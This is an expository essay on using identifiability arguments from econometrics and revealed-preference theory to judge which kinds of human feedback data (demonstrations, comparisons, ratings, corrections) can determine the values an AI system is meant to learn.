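# Using identifiability arguments to decide what alignment data to collect

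## What it means for data to identify a quantity

A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of a stated kind would determine its value, given stated assumptions about how the data arise. Economists developed the idea in the first half of the twentieth century, while trying to infer the behaviour of buyers and sellers from market records. Developers of AI systems now face a similar task when they try to infer what people value from their examples, choices, ratings and corrections. These data are expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, puts one of the smaller contracts for human preference data at about $500,000, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars are spent on data that never reach a final model. An identifiability argument can be worked out before any data are bought, and it can show that a given kind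 of data would not determine the quantity developers want to learn.

### Supply and demand

The standard example is a market for a single good. An economist has a long record of prices and quantities and wants to estimate the demand curve, which gives the amount buyers would take at each price, and the supply curve, which gives the amount sellers would offer. Each entry in the record is a point where the two curves crossed. Both curves shift from period to period for reasons the economist cannot see, so the record contains scattered crossing points rather than either curve. This makes it easy to mistake one curve for the other. As Lewbel recounts in his survey *The Identification Zoo* (2018), Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve that shifts in demand had traced out.

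*Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) uses an imagined prankster to show how little data on prices and quantities can reveal about supply and demand. The prankster knows the true equations. He adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand. He then adds two-fifths of the true demand equation to three-fifths of the true supply equation and presents that as supply. Any data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy his. As long as his demand curve slopes down and his supply curve slopes up, no number of observations can show that his equations are false.

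This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the random shifts. The first row below gives the true curves, where *p* is the price, and the second row gives the prankster's mixtures.

| | Demand | Supply | Price and quantity | Quantity after a tax of 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True curves | 10 − *p* | 2 + *p* | 4 and 6 | 5 |
| Prankster's curves | 7.33 − 0.33*p* | 5.2 + 0.2*p* | 4 and 6 | 5.75 |

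Both pairs of curves cross at the same point, and if the prankster mixes the random shifts in the same proportions, both produce the same cloud of points. But a tax on the good would reduce sales by 1 under the true curves and by only 0.25 under the prankster's. Koopmans cared about the problem because the pattern in old data is enough for prediction only while the market keeps working the same way. When a policy or a change in tastes alters the behaviour behind the pattern, the forecaster needs to know the curves themselves.

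The economist can identify one curve by finding a variable that shifts only the other. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall affects the harvest but not how much buyers want at a given price. Changes in rainfall then move the supply curve along the demand curve, and the crossing points trace out demand. A mixture of the two equations can no longer be mistaken for the demand equation, because it would include rainfall, which the assumptions exclude from demand. A mixture can still be mistaken for the supply equation until the economist finds a variable, such as buyers' income, that shifts only demand. If rainfall turns out not to affect the harvest, it can't be used to identify demand.

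Koopmans also identified the supply curve without the income variable, by assuming that the unobserved shifts in demand are statistically independent of the unobserved shifts in supply. So an assumption can sometimes replace a missing observation, though the answer is then only as reliable as the assumption.

### Identification and estimation

Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* when they predict exactly the same data, so no amount of those data can distinguish them. The true curves and the prankster's are an example. A quantity is *identifiable* when it has the same value in every hypothesis that the assumptions allow and the data cannot rule out.

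By this definition, data can identify part of an answer without identifying the whole. Koopmans gave a case in which demand depends on both this year's income and last year's, and nothing shifts supply alone. The data don't identify the effect of price on demand, but they do identify the ratio of the two income effects, because that ratio is the same in every mixture the prankster can make. Asking whether data are informative is therefore too vague. One has to name a *target*, the quantity the data are meant to identify. When the target concerns values, one also has to state a *behaviour model*, the assumed rule by which a person's values produce the recorded choices, ratings or corrections.

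Data that don't determine a quantity's exact value may still narrow its range. The *identified set* contains all the values of the quantity that remain compatible with unlimited data. Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records only the share of household budgets spent on food. If the average is 30%, the average share for clothing must lie between 0 and 70%, and surveying more households will not narrow that range further. A quantity is fully identified if its identified set has one member and partially identified if the set has several. Partial identification is sometimes enough for a decision. If the decision depends only on whether clothing takes more than three-quarters of the budget on average, the survey already shows that it does not.

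Estimation, unlike identification, concerns how close a finite sample comes to what unlimited data would show. Koopmans separated the two by supposing that the economist already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which a real record can only approach. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, credit him with coining "identifiability", and describe identification as "what" one can learn from data and inference as "how" one learns it. A larger sample makes an estimate less noisy but doesn't fix a failure of identification, so ten times as many market records would still not expose the prankster. A quantity can also be identifiable but very hard to estimate, for instance when the variables that drive a model change almost together and a short record barely separates their effects.

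### Conventions and assumptions

Some gaps in identification are harmless. Suppose someone chooses between tea, coffee and no drink, and an analyst describes the choice with *utilities*, numbers for how much the person wants each option. Only the differences between utilities affect the choice, so adding 5 to all three would not change it, and the data cannot determine their overall level. The analyst can therefore set the utility of no drink to zero. This is a *normalisation*, a convention that picks one member of the identified set without changing any answer that matters.

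A *substantive assumption* also shrinks the identified set, but it does so by making a claim about people or the world that may be false. Lewbel notes that setting the utility of the "choose nothing" option to zero makes no such claim in a one-off choice, but does when choices unfold over time, because it then means that this option is worth the same in every period. Suppose a car owner decides each year whether to keep the car or replace it. Setting the reward for keeping the car to zero every year assumes that a year with a worn-out car is as good as a year with a new one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this sort of assumption "far from innocuous". A model built on it can fit every recorded choice perfectly and still mispredict what owners would do if cars wore out more slowly.

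A good fit therefore does not justify an assumption that identification depends on. Koopmans observed that data can test whether a variable belongs in an equation when the equation is identifiable without the restriction that excludes the variable. If identification depends on that restriction, this test is not available, and support for the restriction has to come from elsewhere.

### Reward functions and the softmax rule

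To ask the same questions about values, we need a way to write them down. The usual framework starts with an *environment*, which consists of a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of behaviour. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count; at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the total. The framework models a person's or system's values as the discounted sum of these rewards. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

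Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Economists study a similar problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In both fields, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. One known cause is *potential shaping*, which adds a discounted difference of state values to a reward function without changing optimal behaviour in that environment.

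The behaviour model most common in both fields is the *softmax rule*, which economists call the logit. A perfect maximiser would nearly always do the same thing in the same situation, and real people do not. The softmax rule makes better options likelier without making them certain:

probability of option *a* = exp(*u*ₐ) / (sum of exp(*u*) over all the options)

Here *u* is an option's utility or, where choices have later consequences, the total discounted value of taking that action and continuing from there. With two options and a utility gap of 1, the better one has probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73%, of being chosen. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%.

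These figures depend on how much randomness the analyst assumes, since someone with gaps twice as wide and choices twice as noisy would behave identically. Even so, the softmax rule adds *cardinal* information (how much better one option is, relative to other differences) to *ordinal* information (which option is better). A person who always picks the better option provides only ordinal information. Under the rule, how often someone picks the worse option measures the gap, so the cardinal information depends on an assumption about people's inconsistency.

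The rule itself also has two observationally equivalent derivations. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists derive it by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, given passing tastes that the analyst cannot see. The machine-learning derivation assumes that people have a direct preference for randomising. Both give the same choice probabilities, so choice data alone cannot show which assumption is correct.

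### Four kinds of data

In a *demonstration*, a person performs the task and the developer records what they did in each situation. For a language model, a demonstration is a written answer to a prompt. Developers usually train the model to imitate these answers directly, without inferring a reward function. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones. Outside language modelling, rewards are sometimes inferred from demonstrations. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

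In a *comparison*, an *evaluator* chooses the better of two outputs. Here, "evaluator" means anyone who supplies comparisons, ratings or corrections. Comparisons are the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits with making language models markedly more helpful and truthful. Developers first train a *reward model*, typically a language model altered to output a single score. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, the softmax rule for two options, in which the probability of preferring one output is a logistic function of the difference between the two outputs' hidden scores. The penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to it. This penalty is 0.31 if the chosen output scores 1 point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point below.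 Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In some interfaces, evaluators also rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these ratings to "better" or "worse" before training.

A *rating* is a grade for one output on its own, either a number or a label of good or bad, and developers can train a model to predict it. A rubric is similar but lists separate criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a method in which a language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the weighted sum of its verdicts becomes the reward. The verdicts show which criteria the answer met, whereas a comparison combines them all into one choice.

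*Corrections* change what the system did. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) cites work in which people correct robots by speaking to them, pushing them, or taking over the controls. A reward learner can treat the corrected behaviour as preferred to the original, and an emergency stop as a sign that stopping was better than continuing. Researchers also combine sources. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops.

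Which kind of feedback is most informative depends on whether the question is about estimation or identification. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many reward functions each kind of feedback ruled out in a small grid world. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most, because a single demonstration ranks the chosen route above all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best and demonstrations fell to third, behind corrections, because an evaluator can compare any two routes, including bad ones that no demonstrator would take. The analysis assumes that evaluators never err and that rewards are weighted sums of known features, so the ranking may not hold for people judging essays. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to choose data by the results of a small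 pilot.

Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function undetermined if the routes available there never involve certain features. For example, no number of trials in a single-storey building will show how much people mind a robot using the stairs. So the first question about each of the four kinds of data, before price or sample size, is which facts about people's values it would leave undetermined no matter how much one collected.

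## How to test whether a kind of data can settle a question about values

To find out what a kind of data would leave undetermined, a developer can, like Koopmans's prankster, construct a rival set of values that fits all the data but gives a different answer to the question. The test has five steps.

1. Name the target.
2. Write down the behaviour model.
3. Find the changes to people's values that would leave the data exactly as they are.
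4. Check whether any of those changes would alter the target. If none would, the data identify it.
5. If one would, look for a further observation that would come out differently once the values had changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is building a coding assistant and wants to know how users value three results: the bug remains (A), the assistant installs a workaround (B), or it repairs the bug fully (C). Two users, Ana and Ben, have these utilities:

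| | A: bug remains | B: workaround | C: full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The company asks each of them to rank the results and assumes that people rank by utility without error. Both answer C, B, A. Changing the utilities without changing their order leaves the ranking the same, so B could be worth anything between 0 and 10, and the company can't tell whether a user is like Ana or like Ben.

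This doesn't matter if the target is the best of the three results, because the answer is C for both users under any change that preserves the order.

But an assistant can't always guarantee a full repair. Suppose it must either install the workaround or attempt a rewrite that is equally likely to repair the bug or leave it in place. If users want the highest expected utility, the rewrite is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 to each of them. The workaround is worth 1 to Ana and 9 to Ben, so the assistant should attempt the rewrite for Ana and install the workaround for Ben. Ana and Ben rank the three outcomes the same way, so collecting more of these rankings would not help the assistant choose.

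Asking whether they would prefer the workaround or the rewrite does distinguish Ana from Ben, because Ana picks the rewrite and Ben picks the workaround. Their answers show whether B is above or below 5, but not its exact value. To narrow it further, the company can vary the rewrite's chance of success. Ana would be indifferent between the two options if that chance were 10%, and Ben if it were 90%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences over all such gambles fix a person's utilities except for the zero point and the unit of measurement.

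These conclusions depend on the behaviour model. If Ana distrusts the stated odds and thinks rewrites succeed one time in twenty, the rewrite is worth only 0.5 to her, so she will choose the workaround and the company will mistake her for someone like Ben. A different model can also make the gamble question unnecessary. Under the softmax rule, Ana would choose the workaround over the unrepaired bug 73% of the time and Ben would do so 99.99% of the time, so repeated comparisons would tell them apart. The company would then be assuming that Ana's errors follow the softmax rule.

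### The general condition

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the third and fourth steps into a single condition. They treat a data source as a function *f*. It takes a reward function *R* and returns the data that *R* would produce if collection never stopped, so the behaviour model is part of *f*. The target is another function, *g*, which takes *R* and returns the answer the developer wants. The data are sure to identify the target if, for every pair of reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂,

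*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

The condition works because a learning algorithm with unlimited data will find some reward function that fits the data, but the data do not determine which one. This does not matter if every reward function that fits gives the same answer. In the example, *f* returns the ranking C, B, A for both Ana and Ben. If *g* returns the best result, it also gives the same answer for both. If *g* returns the better choice between workaround and rewrite, it gives different answers for Ana and Ben, and the condition fails.

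A single pair like Ana and Ben is enough to prove that the data can't settle the question. Proving that it can is harder, because the argument has to cover every pair. Skalse and colleagues do this by working out, for each common data source, the full set of changes to the reward function that can't be detected from the data. A developer with an unusual data source may have no such proof, but can still search by computer for a pair that breaks the condition.

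Data that fails the condition can still settle the question for some people. Suppose the company has asked only the even-odds question, and now wants to know whether to attempt a rewrite with a 30% chance of success, a gamble worth 3. Ben preferred the workaround to a gamble worth 5, so he must also prefer it to one worth 3. Ana's answer shows only that the workaround is worth less than 5 to her. It could be worth more or less than 3, so the company needs to ask her another question.

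Passing the condition does not guarantee that the data will settle the question if *f* is wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely match either perfect optimality or the softmax rule. Their results also assume unlimited data, so they do not show how many answers a developer would need.

### Comparing and combining data sources

We can use the same condition to compare two data sources. The first source is *no more ambiguous* than the second if any two reward functions that produce the same data in the first also produce the same data in the second. Answers about every possible gamble are less ambiguous than a ranking, because they include the ranking and also show how far apart the options are. A ranking is less ambiguous than a record of each person's favourite.

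If data can't settle a question, nothing computed from that data alone can settle it either. A reward model trained only on a ranking, however large, can't resolve a question that the ranking leaves open. For the same reason, developers who reduce strength-of-preference ratings to "better" or "worse" before training may discard information that would have settled a question.

This ordering is only partial, because some sources are *incomparable*, meaning each provides information that the other doesn't. In the coding example, if one survey asks users to compare A with B and another asks them to compare B with C, you can't work out either survey's answers from the other's.

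Skalse and colleagues give a less obvious case with two data sources. The first records the expected total reward from taking each action in each state and continuing from there. The second records the total reward of each complete run. Suppose a robot's action leads with equal chance to either of two rooms, and the rewards for entering them change from 4 and 6 to 0 and 10. The average is still 5, so the expected values stay the same, but the totals of individual runs change. Now suppose that the reward for entering a corridor rises by 9 and the reward for leaving it on the next step falls by 10, a change known as potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss of 10 counts as 9, so every run that starts outside the corridor has the same total as before. But the expected reward from the corridor onwards is 10 lower. Each source reveals only one of the two changes, so a developer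 with both sources would detect both.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that two incomparable sources, X and Y, leave less ambiguity together than either leaves alone. A change in values that alters neither source's data leaves X's data unchanged, so combining the sources cannot add ambiguity. Because X and Y are incomparable, some change in values alters Y's data but not X's. That change can be detected from the combined data but not from X alone, so the combination is strictly less ambiguous than X. The same argument applies to Y.

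The theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Together, the two surveys show that Ana and Ben both rank the results C, B, A, but they don't settle the choice between workaround and rewrite. A developer therefore has to run the test again on the combined data. If the sources are comparable, adding the more ambiguous one may reduce noise but can't shrink the identified set. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the common sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest that collecting data in several environments may help more than adding another type of feedback.

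### How the target changes the verdict

The ranking from Ana and Ben is enough for some purposes and inadequate for others:

| Target | Ana | Ben | Does the ranking identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the choice between any two results | The higher-ranked one | The higher-ranked one | Yes |
| Find the best policy when the assistant can deliver any result | Full repair | Full repair | Yes |
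| Act in a new environment where full repair is uncertain | Rewrite | Workaround | No |
| Measure the welfare gain from a workaround | 1 | 9 | No |

Economists have found the same pattern in real data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, studied American landowners who decide whether to plant crops. Records of these decisions cannot identify the owners' payoffs. With ten states and two actions, for example, the records give ten choice probabilities, but the model has twenty payoffs. An earlier model by Scott closed the gap by assuming that some costs of switching between land uses were zero. The researchers used added data on farmland resale prices to test that assumption, and rejected it.

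Even so, the old and new models predicted the same land-use response to a lasting change in crop returns. The choice data identified that response, so the false assumption did not affect the prediction. The models' predictions differed for a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause, and could even go in opposite directions.

In a market that firms can enter and leave, choice data identify how firms would respond to a fixed grant of 5, because the grant adds the same amount to a firm's payoff whatever it costs to enter. Choice data alone do not identify how firms would respond to a 10% subsidy on entry costs, because the subsidy is worth 5 if entry costs 50 and 10 if entry costs 100, and the data do not reveal that cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues report that choice data identify what people would do if one of their options disappeared, but generally do not identify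 what they would do if actions began to have different consequences. A reward function learned in one environment may therefore mislead when used in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that even small differences between environments can leave the learned reward function almost unconstrained in the ways that matter for the new environment.

Welfare is even harder to identify. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that data cannot identify people's welfare in a new situation without also identifying their behaviour there, and that identifying the behaviour may not be enough. For example, Ana and Ben would both accept a workaround in place of an unrepaired bug, but Ben would gain nine times as much on the scale in the table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, where comparisons can yield a reward model that produces a useful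 policy without measuring anyone's welfare. When the data give only a range for a target such as average welfare, the bounds can be calculated with methods that Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues developed in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

Developers often leave the target unstated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. The emphasis on preferences is not surprising, because they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them on learning from human feedback. The missing definitions are the larger problem, because nobody can check whether an ambiguity alters the target if the target is not stated.

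The same labels can also be used to answer different questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who judge a model's outputs, who may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Suppose most evaluators label an answer harmful. The label might be meant to show how the designers would have judged the answer, whether it would in fact hurt someone, or whether the public wants the model to refuse. A thousand identical labels could be enough to establish what the public wants without establishing whether the answer would hurt anyone.

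### When asking creates the answer

The test so far assumes that people already have values when the developer asks about them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values, such as honesty or health, in ways that depend on context. People may be unable to rank some options, and their preferences change as they learn, reflect or take up a new way of life. If so, there may be no single reward function behind the data, and therefore no fixed value of *g*(*R*) to identify. Collecting more answers would only give a more precise average of how people respond to those questions.

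Some evaluators' answers look like this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an evaluator who rated the same brief exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They concluded that the evaluator had no real preference about it. They also found that one evaluator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. They suspect that this evaluator constructed a preference on the spot, since a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the evaluator has in mind.

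Averaging over many evaluators may not remove the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in a set of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, more consistent evaluators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than less consistent ones did. Removing the least consistent evaluators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Questioning people can also change what they later want. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's stated political attitudes, which shifted how those people intended to vote.

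This evidence doesn't show that stable preferences are rare. When evaluators in the same harm dataset rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Those figures come from only three pairs of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

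A developer can also redefine the target as the judgement a person would make under stated conditions, such as the choice an evaluator would make after reading both answers in full and checking the facts. This target can be well defined even if the evaluator had no opinion beforehand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences of this kind as only a partial solution. If someone's values change because they have learned something, the later judgement is arguably better. If their values simply drift, neither judgement is better informed, and the developer has to decide which one to use.

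Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that human feedback already works this way in practice, because evaluators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness. But the data may also fail to identify which standard evaluators are using. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer the same way every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal that they were applying different standards.

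Judgement under stated conditions has its own identification problem, because developers seldom observe people under exactly those conditions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much one can learn anyway. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65% do so when they must opt out. The target is what customers prefer regardless of the default. Goldin and Reck assume that:

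- the default doesn't affect which option a customer really prefers;
- the company assigns customers to the two defaults at random;
- anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option;
- the default never pushes anyone away from the option it favours.

The 40% who opt in have gone against the default, so they prefer to share their data. By the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out prefer not to. The other 25% would go along with either default. Among the customers who would make the same choice under either default, 40 out of 75, or 53%, prefer to share. Among all customers, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, because we can't tell from their choices what the other 25% prefer. Collecting the same data from more customers would not show whether a majority wants to share.

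Only further evidence or assumptions can narrow the gap. One option is to assume that inconsistent customers have the same preferences as consistent customers of a similar age, income and so on. This assumption calls for caution, because Goldin and Reck found in workplace pension data that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol. Another option is to vary something, such as time pressure, that makes people more likely to follow the default without changing what they want. The answers then reveal the preferences of the people whose consistency it affects.

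A developer could use the same method with evaluators who tend to favour whichever output they see first, by randomising the order, recording it, and calculating the range of possible preferences. This works because almost everyone would agree that the order is irrelevant to which output is better. Wording is harder to dismiss, because a question that draws attention to evasiveness might distort someone's judgement of a neutral answer or remind them of a good reason to mark it down. The developer has to decide which it does before treating the wording as irrelevant.

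## What consistent choices reveal about a ranking

Ana and Ben ranked the three results at the company's request, but a developer often has only a record of what people picked and must infer the ranking from it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to do this with purchases. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. The inference uses the bundles she turned down as well as the one she bought, so it requires a record of her budget.

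### Testing choices for consistency

Suppose Dana gets 4 credits a day to spend on an AI service that sells code reviews and research summaries. Unspent credits expire, and she always prefers more of either product. The bundle (0, 2) means no reviews and two summaries, and prices of (1, 2) mean a review costs 1 credit and a summary costs 2.

On Monday, at prices (1, 2), Dana buys (0, 2). Two reviews would have cost only 2 credits, with 2 left over, so she must strictly prefer (0, 2) to (2, 0). On Tuesday the prices are (2, 1) and she buys (2, 0), although two summaries would have cost only 2 credits. She now seems to prefer (2, 0) to (0, 2), and no fixed ranking allows both preferences. Perhaps her tastes changed overnight, or one purchase was a mistake.

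Under Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference*, someone who buys one bundle when another is affordable never buys the other when the first is affordable. It still permits cycles of three or more bundles, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker's *strong axiom* of 1950 forbids cycles of any length.

*The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964; published in a journal in 1967) deals with finite lists of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states Afriat's theorem: a list of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one. A preference is strict when the refused bundle would have cost less than the buyer spent, as in both of Dana's purchases. Economists call the absence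 of such cycles the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*.

One can check the condition by looking for a utility level *u* for each day's bundle and a positive number λ for what a credit was worth that day. For any two days *i* and *j*, these must satisfy

*u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle *j* at day *i*'s prices − amount spent on day *i*).

In words, a bundle that would have cost 3 credits more than Dana spent can be better than her purchase by at most 3 credits' worth, and one that would have cost 2 credits less must be worse by at least 2 credits' worth. No numbers meet these conditions for Dana, because her purchases require Tuesday's bundle to be worse than Monday's and Monday's to be worse than Tuesday's. When such numbers do exist, we can use them to build a utility function that fits every purchase. That function always has diminishing returns, so purchases of this kind can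 never show that a person's real utility doesn't have them.

### What a consistent record leaves open

Now suppose that Dana buys (4, 0) on Monday and (0, 4) on Tuesday. Each bundle would have cost 8 credits on the day she bought the other, so she never refused either of them. Her purchases pass Afriat's test, but they don't show which of the two bundles she prefers. Here are two utility functions that fit both days:

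| Dana's utility | Monday, prices (1, 2) | Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | Utility of (4, 0) | Utility of (0, 4) | Wednesday, prices (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × reviews + summaries | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4.4 | 4 | (4, 0) |
| reviews + 1.1 × summaries | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4.4 | (0, 4) |

If the service alternated between Monday's and Tuesday's prices for a year, the two functions would still predict the same purchases. Their predictions differ at prices of (1, 1), where (4, 0) and (0, 4) both cost 4 credits. But Dana could buy (2, 2) at those prices. That would show that she likes (2, 2) at least as much as either of the other bundles, but not which of those two she prefers. Offering her only (4, 0) and (0, 4) would force her to choose between them.

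Passing a consistency test shows that some ranking fits the data, but not which one. Sometimes it doesn't even show that the person chose according to a ranking. Suppose prices stay at (1, 1) and Dana's allowance rises from 4 credits to 8. If she spends her full allowance each time, her two purchases can't contradict each other, even if she buys at random, because she couldn't have afforded the second purchase with the first allowance.

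A consistent record can still put limits on a preference. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to recover preferences and forecast purchases from such data without assuming a formula for utility. Suppose the service wants to know how many reviews Dana would find as good as four summaries. On Tuesday she could have bought two reviews but bought four summaries, so the answer is at least two. Her purchases so far set no upper limit. If she buys four reviews on Wednesday, when four summaries cost the same, the answer is between two and four.

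Similarly, Dana's two purchases determine one forecast exactly but don't constrain another. If prices became (1, 3), she would have to buy (4, 0) again to stay consistent, because any other way of spending 4 credits would have cost less than 4 on Monday, when she chose (4, 0) instead. At prices of (1, 1), she could spend her credits on any mixture without contradicting her earlier choices.

Such bounds assume that all the choices follow one ranking. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* that Varian's method may reveal too little about people who obey the weak axiom but don't maximise a utility function. They derive other bounds for that case.

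Even a complete ranking would determine Dana's utility function only up to an increasing transformation. As with Ana and Ben, any change to the numbers that preserves their order fits the ranking equally well. For example, squaring the top function in the table would not change what she buys at any price. The ranking does determine her rate of exchange, since one review is worth 1.1 summaries to her whether or not the function is squared, but not the strength of her preference or how her gains compare with another customer's.

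### When more choices recover the ranking

Economists call the complete schedule of what Dana would buy at every possible combination of prices and income her *demand function*. Even if the service knew this whole function, it might not be able to infer her ranking. Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, found that a demand function does not always determine the preferences behind it. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022) describes his counterexample, a continuous demand function that two different preferences both generate.

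Mas-Colell also gave conditions that exclude such cases, summarised in *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022). The person must prefer more to less, like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse one, and have preferences that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how abruptly they can change. *Recoverability revisited* (Hosoya, 2020) puts a related limit on behaviour instead. If a small change in income never produces a disproportionately large change in purchases, and the purchases range widely enough, only one preference in a broad class fits them. A finite record can't confirm either limit, because an abrupt change could always occur at incomes nobody tested.

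A company sees only a finite number of purchases, never a whole demand function. Kübler and colleagues study what a growing list of one person's purchases reveals. They assume that her preferences are smooth and that her budgets eventually lead her to buy bundles close to every possible one. If she strictly prefers one bundle to another, some finite number of purchases will reveal it. But no single number is enough for all pairs, so even after a million purchases the record will leave some pair unranked, perhaps two very similar bundles. Forecasting is easier because, for any bounded range of prices with a minimum above zero, the company can use a large enough record to predict her purchases throughout the range as precisely as it wants.

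Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study choices between pairs of options, which is closer to how developers question evaluators. They prove that any sequence of rankings that fits the growing data will converge on the true one, under three main conditions:

- The experimenter draws options from every part of the range and eventually asks about every pair of them.
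- The person has no broad regions of indifference. Whenever one option is at least as good as another, there must be a strict preference between two options very close to them.
- The set of rankings under consideration is *closed*, so that a sequence of permitted rankings can't converge on a forbidden one.

Without a restriction like this, we could learn nothing about a person's ranking from their choices, because someone indifferent between all options could have made any choices.

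Chambers and colleagues show that without closedness, estimates can converge to the wrong ranking even when unlimited comparisons would identify the right one. Their example uses numbers between 0 and 1, which we can treat as scores for how thorough an answer is. Suppose an evaluator always prefers the more thorough of two answers, and the experimenter compares many answers but never an empty one, which scores 0. If the least thorough answer tested so far scores 0.01, the data also fit a ranking that reverses below 0.01 and puts the empty answer level with the best. Testing an answer at 0.001 rules out that ranking but not one that reverses below 0.001. If the experimenter keeps fitting rankings of this kind as the data grow, the estimates converge to one in which the empty answer ties with every other answer.

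The solution is to exclude the misleading rankings in advance. For bundles of goods, assuming that more of everything is better and that preferences satisfy a mild form of transitivity is enough. When options differ only in thoroughness, assuming that more is better would assume the answer, but in Dana's case we would still have to learn from her choices how she trades off reviews against summaries.

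A version of the theorem covers people who make mistakes, as long as they pick the better option more than half the time in every pair. The experimenter then chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. This could require an enormous amount of data. For gambles over three prizes, if the error rate stays a fixed distance below one half, halving the permitted error in the estimate multiplies the sample size required by Chambers and colleagues' guarantee by about 65,000. That is a worst-case figure, and a real study might need far less data.

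Assumptions can also reduce the range of questions we have to ask. If a person maximises expected utility, choices within a small region of gambles determine the ranking of all gambles with the same prizes. Someone who treats a 1% risk of disaster differently from a 50% risk would violate that assumption, and questions about even odds alone would not reveal the violation.

### Refused or overlooked

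All these inferences depend on knowing the menu. If the service knew that Dana bought (4, 0) but had lost the prices, it could infer nothing about her preferences, because (4, 0) might have been the only bundle she could afford. For the same reason, we can't infer anything about a user's preferences from a log that records which answer the user accepted but not which other answers were available.

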